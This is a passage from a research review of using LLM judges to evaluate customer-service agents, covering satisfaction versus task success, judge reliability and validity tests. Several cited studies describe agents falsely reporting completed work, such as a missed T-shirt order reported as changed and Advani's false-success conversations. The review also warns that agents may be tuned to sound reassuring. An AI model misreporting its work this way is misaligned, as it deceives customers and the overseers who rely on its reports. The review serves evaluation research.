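However, the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.19), so exceeding that level of agreement does not guarantee that a judge is good. The customers were also simulated, so nobody could ask them whether they were satisfied, and both judges and annotators had instructions to ignore whether the task had succeeded.

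The Airbnb study of support notes provides a stronger kind of evidence, because Wu and colleagues measured both the judge and the annotators against an expert auditor. GPT-4o had the higher F1 on each of the three questions:

| Question about the note | GPT-4o: accuracy | Annotators: accuracy | GPT-4o: F1 | Annotators: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the customer's issue? | 97.4% | 95.9% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
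| Does it record what staff promised? | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Is it true to the conversation? | 93.5% | 92.9% | 0.53 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o beat a human result that already combined three passes by majority vote, and it was about 15 times faster.

The accuracy figures show why percent agreement can mislead. For truthfulness, the published numbers imply that only about 5% of the notes had the label that F1 treats as positive, presumably the faulty ones. A program that called every note truthful would have been about 95% accurate, more accurate than both GPT-4o and the annotators. Kappa works out at roughly 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for the annotators. Neither is especially good, and about six in ten of GPT-4o's positive labels on this question were wrong.

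These results come from narrow questions about short notes. They support using a judge to check whether the kettle agent's note mentions the 40-dollar refund. They don't directly support using one to assess whether the customer had a good experience, which is a much broader question.

### Whether abstract goals are harder to judge

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that judges are reliable on concrete criteria and unreliable on abstract ones. If this pattern holds, a company could automate the concrete judgments and leave the abstract ones to people. The paper describes an agent built for the bank NatWest that talks to customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and passes them to the right team. The bank's experts tried the agent and answered yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and GPT-4.1 acted as the judge.

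The judge and the experts agreed 79% to 92% of the time on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the closing summary. (The paper's conclusion gives the range as 76% to 92%.) They agreed only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration.

The difference between 79% agreement on compliance and 60% on empathy may be smaller than it looks. Suppose the judge and the experts each passed 85% of conversations on compliance. They would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, so 79% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.18. If both split their empathy labels evenly, 60% agreement would give a kappa of 0.20. Atreya and colleagues report neither the proportions nor the number of conversations, so readers can't calculate the actual kappas. The experts had also played the customer in the chats, so they knew whether a chat had been frustrating, while the judge had to infer it from the text.

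Several smaller results point the same way:

- *SocialPersona* (2026) had three annotators rate 30 personalised replies. Their alpha was 0.79 for fluency, 0.71 for concreteness and 0.65 for coverage, which the paper considers the most subjective. Agreement between people and the two judges was also lowest on coverage.
- *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) used practice consultations for medical students. Two people per dialogue rated 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and hardly agreed at all. With a checklist, the judge and human evaluators agreed moderately across all the types of consultation, and strongly in those that involved only a patient and no documents.
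- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that judges and people agreed closely on factual questions. On healthcare advice, judges gave too little weight to whether the patient could afford the treatment or needed reassurance.

The counterexamples are at least as strong. How fairly an agent treats an angry customer is about as abstract as criteria get, yet three annotators who scored 200 of Ng and colleagues' simulated complaints agreed closely. GPT-5 agreed with them too:

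| Criterion | Annotators with each other | GPT-5 with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent treats the customer | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| How the process runs | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether the remedy suits the harm | 0.77 | 0.79 |

These Spearman correlations slightly favor GPT-5, because the researchers compared it with the annotators' combined scores but compared the annotators with each other in pairs. The remedy, arguably the most concrete of the three, had the lowest agreement in both columns.

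In another study, GPT-4o agreed with human raters most closely on empathy, which had caused problems at NatWest. For *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who grew more hostile or kept making excuses for bad behaviour. GPT-4o and three annotators scored 70 of the resulting dialogues. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the annotators' average was 0.65 for empathy, 0.54 for a respectful tone, 0.38 for being specific and engaging, and 0.34 for ethical guidance.

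The annotators were about equally consistent on all four, so differences in human agreement don't explain why GPT-4o did so much worse on ethical guidance. The average of three annotators' scores had a reliability of about 0.70, but the figure for a single annotator is about 0.44, so one person's score can contain a lot of noise.

*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) found that pairs of experts agreed moderately on conflict resolution and project management, both broad skills. Their kappas were between 0.45 and 0.64, even after several rounds of practice. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

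Judges can also disagree with people on a concrete criterion. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three LLM judges rate how 25 models behaved. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, people and judges agreed most on how guarded the models were (0.63) and least on how deferential they were (0.25). Verbosity came fourth out of five, at 0.53, even though length is easy to measure. The judges were largely rating length, since their verbosity ratings correlated with it at 0.87. People's ratings correlated with length at only 0.44; people don't find a long answer wordy when they need all of it.

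The abstractness of a goal is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge will agree with people. It probably matters more whether the judge and the raters use the same detailed rubric, as they did for the complaints, and how much the conversations differ in quality. Ng and colleagues tested seven agents, some much better than others, which makes high correlations easier to get. This effect can be large, since on CANDOR the same judges were right on over 90% of extreme pairs but under 70% of general ones. A shop comparing two similar versions of its kettle agent has a harder task, because the conversations will probably differ less in quality.

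### When raters legitimately differ

All these comparisons treat disagreement between people as error. Some of it is, as when a tired rater misses the line where the agent promised a refund. But people can also disagree because they want different things from a conversation, even when they understand it perfectly.

In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two responses. All seven said that response A was more qualified and response B more direct, but two thought A was better overall and five chose B. The 21 language models that made the same comparison were similarly divided, with 8 choosing A and 13 choosing B.

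Two of those seven people, picked at random, had only a 52% chance of agreeing on the better response. They agreed completely about what the responses were like but disagreed about how much directness is worth. The low agreement did not come from careless raters or unclear instructions, and more training would not make either side wrong.

When five of seven people prefer B and two prefer A, no judge can do well by the usual standard. A judge that chooses B agrees with 71% of them, and one that chooses A agrees with 29%. Researchers often treat the majority vote as the correct answer, which raises the score for choosing B to 100% but leaves the two people who preferred A out of the data. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give a conversation a 1 and half give it a 5, a judge that gives it a 3 matches the average exactly but doesn't match any rater's score.

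Suppose the kettle agent can write either "you should receive 40 dollars, subject to a final check" or "your 40 dollars will arrive on Friday". Raters may agree that the first is more careful and the second clearer, but still disagree about which is better service. The shop can settle this in the rubric. If it has been embarrassed by broken promises, it can tell raters to favor caution, and those who prefer the clearer message can still apply the rule. Agreement would then rise because the shop had chosen a definition, but this wouldn't show which message customers prefer.

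A shop that doesn't want to choose can keep the individual ratings and look at how they split. It can also ask about the qualities separately from the overall verdict, as the *JudgeProfile* example did. If raters disagree even about which message is clearer, the instructions probably need work. If they agree on that and differ only on the verdict, the split shows that their preferences differ, which a single score from a judge would hide.

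Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Bavaresco and colleagues found that on graded tasks all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features. For the kettle shop, a specialist in its refund policy and a member of the public could both be reasonable raters, but the specialist is more likely to notice that the agent gave a refund for a kettle the customer had dropped.

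## Satisfied customers and completed tasks

A judge that agrees with human raters is only useful if the raters are in a position to know the answer. A refund specialist may not know how the customer felt about the chat, and the customer may not know whether the shop has paid. What a judge should match therefore depends on the question:

| What the shop wants to know | What a judge should match |
|---|---|
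| Did the customer like the conversation? | The customer's own rating |
| Did the agent follow the refund policy? | A trained specialist's verdict |
| Did the customer get the 40 dollars? | The payment records |

Tuning an LLM judge to match ordinary raters can be a mistake when the question needs expertise. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Some replies endorsed the poster's view of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame, which could make a conflict worse. Ordinary raters, deciding by majority vote, noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Two LLM judges agreed substantially with the trained raters. Judges tuned to match the ordinary raters would probably have missed many of the same endorsements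 that those raters missed.

### How τ²-bench checks an outcome

To compare satisfaction with what actually happened, researchers need conversations with a verified outcome. Many use τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, two benchmarks from Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe how a task works:

1. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about who they are and what they want.
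2. The agent receives a policy and a set of tools that can read or change a database of invented customers and orders.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. The customer never sees the agent's tool calls.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct result. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed.

The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money. The agent can word its replies however it likes. To pass, it must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and tell the customer the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. If the kettle refund were a task like this, an agent that reported a refund after a failed tool call would score 0.

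*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and adds 114 in which the customer has a phone problem. In the new tasks, the customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the program checks whether the phone works at the end.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes automatic checks for agent tasks. It too gives the database priority over the agent's messages, which are easy to fake.

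The checks also have gaps. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. Zhang and colleagues note that τ-bench has needed repairs after outside audits. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated retail customers, including 12% with critical errors, and 16% for the simulated phone customers, including 6% with critical errors.

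### The GAUGE study

GAUGE, a September 2026 study by Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon, used τ²-bench to test whether satisfaction is a good sign of success. Its main collection contains about 3,700 transcripts of retail and airline tasks from 25 agent configurations. The configurations used models from six developers, most run at two temperatures (a setting that controls how much a model's output varies).

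A smaller collection of 720 transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, in 12 configurations. The researchers deliberately weakened four of these configurations, for example by stopping the agent after six steps. They also gave each simulated customer one of six personalities, such as cooperative, impatient or anxious.

Three people rated 150 transcripts of this second kind on a scale from 1 to 7. They saw only what the customer could see and didn't know whether the agent had completed the task. They were instructed to rate how it felt to be served, and warned that service can feel great even when the agent doesn't solve the problem.

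The three raters agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.79. Two LLM judges tracked their satisfaction scores about as well as people tracked each other's, with correlations of 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.83 for GPT-5.5, compared with a human ceiling of 0.85. A company that validated its judge only against human raters would have considered these results very good.

But the raters' satisfaction had almost nothing to do with whether the agent had completed the task:

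| Raters' average score | Conversations | Failed the task | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (5 or higher) | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied (below 5) | 110 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All | 150 | 86 | 57.3% |

Of the conversations that satisfied the raters, 57.5% failed, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample, so satisfaction did not predict whether a conversation succeeded. If 90% of all the conversations had failed, the same 57.5% would have made satisfaction a useful sign of success. The raters also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these scores predicted success either.

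The failure rate depends on where the researchers draw the line for "satisfied". A measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids this by using every score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure:

AUC = (pairs in which the success scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two of the kettle shop's conversations ended in a refund and scored 6 and 4, while two ended without one and scored 5 and 3. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs. The success scored higher in three of them, all but the pair of 4 and 5, so the AUC is 0.75. A judge that always scores successes higher has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of about 0.5. The human raters' satisfaction scores had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

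One of the failed tasks that still satisfied customers was a request to change all of a customer's pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The agent missed one of the orders but reported that it had made the changes, and the customer left happy. The raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

### What the judge could see

Bodhwani and colleagues wrote two very different prompts for their LLM judges and tested both on the main collection, where 40.2% of all conversations failed. The table gives the results, counting a score of 5 or higher as acceptance:

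| | Supervisor prompt | Shopper prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's role | A supervisor deciding whether the agent is safe to release | A shopper who has just finished the chat |
| What it sees | The customer's goal and the full transcript, including tool calls | Only the messages the customer could see |
| What it scores | Following policy, resolving the task, efficiency, professionalism | Satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness, willingness to return |
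| Failure rate among accepted conversations | 20.0% | 32.7% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The supervisor prompt halved the failure rate. With the shopper prompt, accepted conversations failed a little less often than average, but across all scores the judge did no better than guessing.

A judge that sees only the messages can catch a failure only if they show some sign of it, such as an apology or a complaint, and many failures leave no sign. Of the 1,485 failed conversations in the main collection, 96.5% ended normally rather than being cut short. In one, an airline customer asked the agent to rebook a trip in business class as cheaply as possible, then thanked it warmly. The rebooking was wrong, but the judge with the shopper prompt gave the conversation 7 out of 7, while GPT-5.4 with the supervisor prompt gave it 1.

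Evidence doesn't help if the judge overlooks it. The judge with the supervisor prompt also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although the tool calls showed which orders the agent had changed. People overlook evidence too. In a separate set of maths tutoring conversations, a tutor asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. It correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The person rating the conversation gave it 10 out of 10.

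Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it is given, not on how capable the model is. The evidence surely matters, but their comparison can't show how much, because the prompts also gave the judge different roles and asked different questions. A supervisor looking for uncompleted tasks should find more of them than a shopper thinking about tone, even from the same transcript. A cleaner test would use the supervisor prompt twice, once with the tool calls and once without.

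The benefit was also much smaller on the 150 conversations that people rated. With the supervisor prompt, 47.6% of the conversations Opus 4.8 accepted and 50.9% of those GPT-5.5 accepted had failed, compared with the base rate of 57.3%. A company therefore shouldn't expect the tool calls and a stricter prompt to halve its failure rate.

The supervisor scores were more useful as averages, which ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as the database checks did. The averages were less reliable for similar agents, and Opus 4.8 scored other Claude models relatively generously.

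### How far the finding holds

The human result comes from three raters and only 40 satisfying conversations. Leaving out any one rater gives a failure rate between 56.4% and 60.5%, close to the original 57.5%. The small sample is a bigger limitation, since it is compatible with a true failure rate from about 42% to 72%. The correlation between satisfaction and success is stronger evidence because it uses all 150 conversations. It was −0.15, which makes a strong positive link very unlikely in this kind of conversation.

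But this kind of conversation may be unusual. The worst mismatch came from the agent that the researchers stopped after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, yet the raters gave it an average of 4.6, close to the highest among the 12 configurations. Each reply in these transcripts looks helpful until the conversation stops, but a real customer would notice that the agent had stopped replying.

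The simulated personalities probably weakened the link as well. With the shopper prompt, average scores ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 across personalities. Anxious and sceptical customers succeeded equally often, but their scores differed by 1.2 points. If a grumpy customer makes even a successful conversation unpleasant to read, satisfaction scores become a weaker indicator of success.

The database check also gives no partial credit. In the T-shirt case, 12 of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, so 5.5 was a reasonable score for the service even though the task failed.

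Another of the study's tests suggests that satisfaction isn't always useless. Bodhwani and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.4 playing the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Model playing the customer | All conversations that failed | Satisfying conversations that failed (shopper prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 69.8% |

They compare the last column with 20%, the most they think a good release test should allow, and conclude that the gap between satisfaction and success persists. They are right, but the satisfying conversations failed less often than average with both simulated customers. The judge's estimate of satisfaction therefore contained some information about success, though far too little to rely on.

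#### Simulated and real customers

Simulated customers may hide problems that real people would complain about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. People also wrote far more short messages and were more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and up to 77.8% when models did.

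The model playing the customer also makes a difference. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same agent on the retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the tasks. On the tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39% of the time with American participants. On the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time. (Some of this shift is expected, because five simulated runs per task give only a rough success rate.)

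The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Tests with simulated customers predicted its success less accurately for the second group, so a shop that relies only on such tests could miss such a difference.

#### Raters who had the conversation themselves

GAUGE's raters were readers, not customers, and someone who actually wanted the T-shirts might have checked more carefully. The study by Zhou and colleagues is a useful test of this because each participant rated their own conversation. After finishing a task, they said whether the agent had succeeded:

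| Result of the automatic check | Participants who said the task had succeeded |
|---|---|
| Failed | 70.6% |
| Passed | About 67% |

The participants' judgments of success therefore predicted the check's result no better than the GAUGE raters' satisfaction did. The participants also rated the agent's efficiency and the overall conversation almost the same whether the check had passed or failed.

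A participant could disagree with the check without being wrong. An agent gets full marks for correctly refusing a request, but a customer who was refused a refund may reasonably say that the task failed. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge errors in some of the tasks and checks. Still, the 70.6% is hard to explain unless many participants, who couldn't see the database either, believed an agent that hadn't done what they asked.

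The same study suggests that judges match readers better than they match customers. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations more favourably than the participants did, overestimating how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the overall score by 18%. But it rated task completion slightly lower than they did. These are differences in average scores, so GPT-5.1 could still have ranked the conversations in a similar order to the participants.

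#### Satisfaction after the chat

Both studies collected ratings from people who would never find out the outcome. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were role-playing, so none of them was waiting for a real refund. The kettle customer is waiting for one, and may regret giving a high rating when the money doesn't arrive.

Satisfaction and success could therefore be much more closely linked a week later than when the chat closes, but neither study measured this. A shop could test it by sending half its surveys immediately and half after a week. If the later ratings predict refunds much better, the problem is the timing of the survey rather than satisfaction itself.

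Bodhwani and colleagues regard satisfaction as a valid measure of experience and treat it as complementary to success, so a company should check both before it releases an agent. They object to using one in place of the other. This matters most when a company repeatedly adjusts an agent to raise its score, because the easiest way to raise satisfaction may be to make the agent sound more reassuring.

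### Judges and customers' own ratings

Customers' own ratings are the best evidence of how they felt, and outsiders can find these hard to predict. In the Alexa Prize competition, Amazon's customers chatted with experimental "socialbots" about anything they liked, then rated from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with the bot again. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, had annotators estimate the customers' satisfaction in 929 of these conversations. The annotators' estimates had a correlation of only 0.22 with the customers' ratings.

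Social chat is particularly hard to judge because the customer has no set goal, so an annotator can't tell whether they got what they wanted. In Hong and Potteiger's support chats, where customers did have a goal, GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the customers' ratings at 0.65. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the kettle shop can reasonably expect results closer to Hong and Potteiger's.

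Newer models still have trouble when satisfaction depends on personal needs. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports to suit a particular scientist. It describes the scientist's interests using papers the scientist chose, then suggests ways to tailor the report. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists used the tool and made 1,044 judgments of its descriptions, suggestions and reports. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. Their complaints included descriptions that exaggerated their expertise and suggestions that were too narrow.

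Four LLM judges then predicted whether a scientist had liked or disliked an item. They received the same background material as the scientist, a definition of the possible problem, and six examples. The test included two liked items for each disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right about two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that.

The test was deliberately difficult, because one of the two liked items closely resembled the disliked one in style. Balepur and colleagues also accept that a different prompt, or a model trained on more of this feedback, might succeed. The result is a stronger warning about personalised service than about refunds, because a scientist's opinion of a research report depends on years of specialised work, while most customers seeking a 40-dollar refund want much the same thing.

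Customers' ratings depend partly on what they expected, so even a perfect prediction of those ratings would not necessarily measure how good the agent is. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models on three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. Beforehand, each person saw a page describing the model. A third saw an accurate description, a third saw a description of a stronger model, and the rest saw a description of a weaker one.

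People who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on how it was described to them.

The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings, using one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for perceived intelligence. They report standardised coefficients, which here work like correlations:

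| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

Neither figure in the bottom row is statistically significant, but the contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, so noise could hide a modest effect. The same people also reported both their expectations and their impressions, which tends to make the two agree. The quality scores were still good enough to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, so they weren't just noise.

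The kettle shop could therefore change its ratings without changing its agent. A customer whose refund takes three days may be annoyed if the shop promised an instant refund in the chat window, but pleasantly surprised if it promised one within a week. An LLM judge that receives only the transcript can't take that promise into account.

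## Whether a judge's scores are stable, and whether they measure the right thing

If the kettle shop runs its judge twice on the same conversation, the two scores may differ. The judge may also give the same wrong score both times, which is harder to notice. Measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences, keeps these two faults apart by splitting a score into three parts:

score = true value + systematic error + random error

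*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links reliability to random error, which changes from run to run, and validity to systematic error, which recurs in every run. A reliable judge therefore repeats its scores. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) explains that a judge is valid when people can interpret its scores in terms of the concept they set out to measure. In the kettle case, to be valid, a high score for resolution has to mean that the customer got what the policy allows.

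Reliability doesn't guarantee validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading. If it is stuck at 20 degrees, its readings are perfectly consistent but correct only when the room is at 20 degrees. Similarly, a judge that gives every conversation a four is perfectly reliable, but its scores are correct only for conversations that deserve a four.

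A judge's scores can remain stable even when they agree less with human scores. Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer five times and measured agreement among the five scores using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.91 when the prompt included criteria and a reference answer, and 0.90 when it included neither. But the scores from the second prompt matched human scores much less closely, so a company that tested only repeatability would have missed the difference.

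Some reliability statistics depend on the answers being judged as well as on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. KR-20, a standard coefficient that measures how consistently a checklist's items separate good answers from bad ones, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it didn't reveal the judge's mistakes. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 when only the variation in answer quality changed.

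### What makes scores move

The easiest kind of stability to test is whether a judge gives the same verdict when it is run again. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges using about 541,000 judgments of paired answers. It cites earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0, the most predictable setting, but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1. Its own tests all used a temperature of 0, and test-retest reliability averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder collection labelled for objective correctness.

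Even at a temperature of 0, a judge's scores can change when the software that runs the model is updated. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on simulated refund requests with deliberately added faults. On four types of fault, one judge flagged 34% to 76% of cases in August. In October, with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software, it flagged 20% to 26%.

When a model judges two conversations as a pair, their order can affect its choice more than their content does. Züfle and colleagues asked their small models which of two CANDOR conversations had gone better, and Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 picked the first one about 90% of the time. They presented the extreme pairs in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first conversation is right exactly half the time. Phi-4 got 50.0% of these pairs right, compared with 93.6% when it scored the recordings one at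 a time. Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well with both methods, at 91.0% for pairs and 90.3% for single scores.

Norman and colleagues found much less position bias in most of their judges. They also used both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen, the most position-biased judge, also had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and some models might do better with it on.

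Position bias is worst when the two answers are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that it could almost disappear when one chatbot was much better than the other. This is a problem for the kettle shop, which is most likely to want a judge when two versions of its agent are hard to tell apart.

A prompt's wording can change the verdicts too, and repeated runs of one prompt won't reveal this, as Zhu points out. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether suggestions for improving websites were useful. The model approved 43% of the suggestions that human experts had rejected. When the researchers added one sentence asking it to be conservative, its kappa with the experts rose from 0.40 to 0.48. But only 43 suggestions had human ratings, so a few changed verdicts could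 account for the increase.

Judges seem to be less biased by answer length than they used to be. Norman and colleagues report a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths for all 21 judges, while studies from 2023 found much larger effects. The new correlations are surprisingly low, since even an unbiased judge should favour longer answers somewhat if they tend to be better. The researchers used a single pairwise prompt and warn against assuming that length no longer matters elsewhere. A shop that scores conversations one at a time would still have to test for length bias.

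Judges are still often lenient. In Zhu's study, the judge credited answers with 10.4% of the checklist items they lacked, but missed only 0.1% of the items they contained. Such leniency raises the scores of weak agents most. If a judge passes 10% of failed conversations and never fails a successful one, an agent that resolves 80 of 100 conversations scores 82, while one that resolves 40 scores 46.

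### Testing validity with edits

All these tests ask whether a verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A stuck thermometer would pass every one of them. Chen and colleagues add the opposite test, which is whether the verdict changes when something relevant does. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and J(Tx) its verdict after an edit T. They define two probabilities:

S = P[J(Tx) = J(x)], for edits that leave the construct unchanged

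R = P[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)], for edits that alter the construct

S stands for invariance and R for sensitivity. A valid judge needs both to be high:

| | High R | Low R |
|---|---|---|
| High S | Valid | Stable, but misses real changes |
| Low S | May be changing its verdict at random | Invalid |

Neither S nor R is enough alone. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging S and R doesn't help, because both of these useless judges would get 0.5. R also counts changes of verdict in the wrong direction, so a shop would have to check the direction separately.

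Chen and colleagues applied the test to overclaiming in scientific text, meaning claims that go beyond their evidence. One language model wrote small edits and another screened them. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made a claim more certain, for example by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed only the formatting, word order or style.

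Three annotators then judged whether each edit strengthened the sentence's claim, without knowing which version was the original. By majority vote, 246 edits changed the claim and 96 didn't. Edits that only added length were dropped because the annotators couldn't agree on whether they were harmless.

Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences. For each judge, the researchers chose the cut-off between verdicts so that S was at least 0.90:

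| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits (S) but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered (R). The researchers chose the cut-offs to produce a high S, so the finding is how low R was at that level of stability. The judges changed their verdicts about six times as often after an edit that mattered as after a harmless one, but even the best judge missed more than two in five of the edits that mattered.

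These are mostly small, cheap models, and larger ones may do better. A coarse scale can also hide a change that a judge has detected. The study didn't test judges on customer conversations, so applying the result to customer experience is an inference.

The inference is most plausible for promises. The judges detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge. A support agent leaves out a needed hedge when it writes "your money will arrive on Friday" but knows only that it should. A judge with the same weakness would often miss this error.

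### Editing the kettle conversation

The kettle shop could run this test on its own conversations. Whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion, so the shop has to decide what each one should do to each score:

| Edit | Resolution score | Tone score |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry about the kettle" becomes "I apologise for the damaged kettle" | Same | About the same |
| The refund call fails, but the agent's words stay the same | Much lower | Same |
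| The agent becomes curt, but the refund goes through | Same | Lower |

A judge that sees only the messages can't detect the second edit. Mohammadi ran a similar test with a scripted support agent that handled refunds correctly. A program added one fault at a time to copies of the agent's work. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged, including one in which the agent refunded the wrong amount.

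The judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, saw only the request and the reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the cases with these faults, but it flagged the fault-free originals exactly as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of originals flagged from the share of faulty copies flagged. The difference was zero, as it had to be, because the judge saw identical text in both versions.

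When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free cases. Mohammadi also tried showing it every step but asking only about the reply. The added evidence raised the difference from 0 to 0.69, and the instructions to check each step raised it to 1.00. The GAUGE study could not separate these two effects because it changed the judge's evidence and instructions together.

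The 14B judge was poor at checking the reply itself. When the program added an unfounded promise, of the kind a support agent might invent, the judge caught only 18% of cases, even when it was shown every step. An 8B model flagged 99% of all the faults, but it also flagged every fault-free case.

Mohammadi's agent followed a fixed six-step procedure, so a missing step was easy to spot, but real agents fail in messier ways. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five judges on τ²-bench conversations in which the agent either succeeded or falsely reported success. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even when the judge received the full task specification. Confident phrases such as "successfully" made judges more likely to accept a conversation, whether or not the task was complete. All five judges are now fairly old,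 but they relied on the agent's wording even though they had tool results to check.

### Confusion between criteria

The last edit in the kettle table tests whether the agent's tone affects the judge's score for resolution. If the agent is curt but still pays the refund, the resolution score should not change. Psychologists call this kind of error the halo effect in human raters, where a good impression in one respect raises the ratings for everything else.

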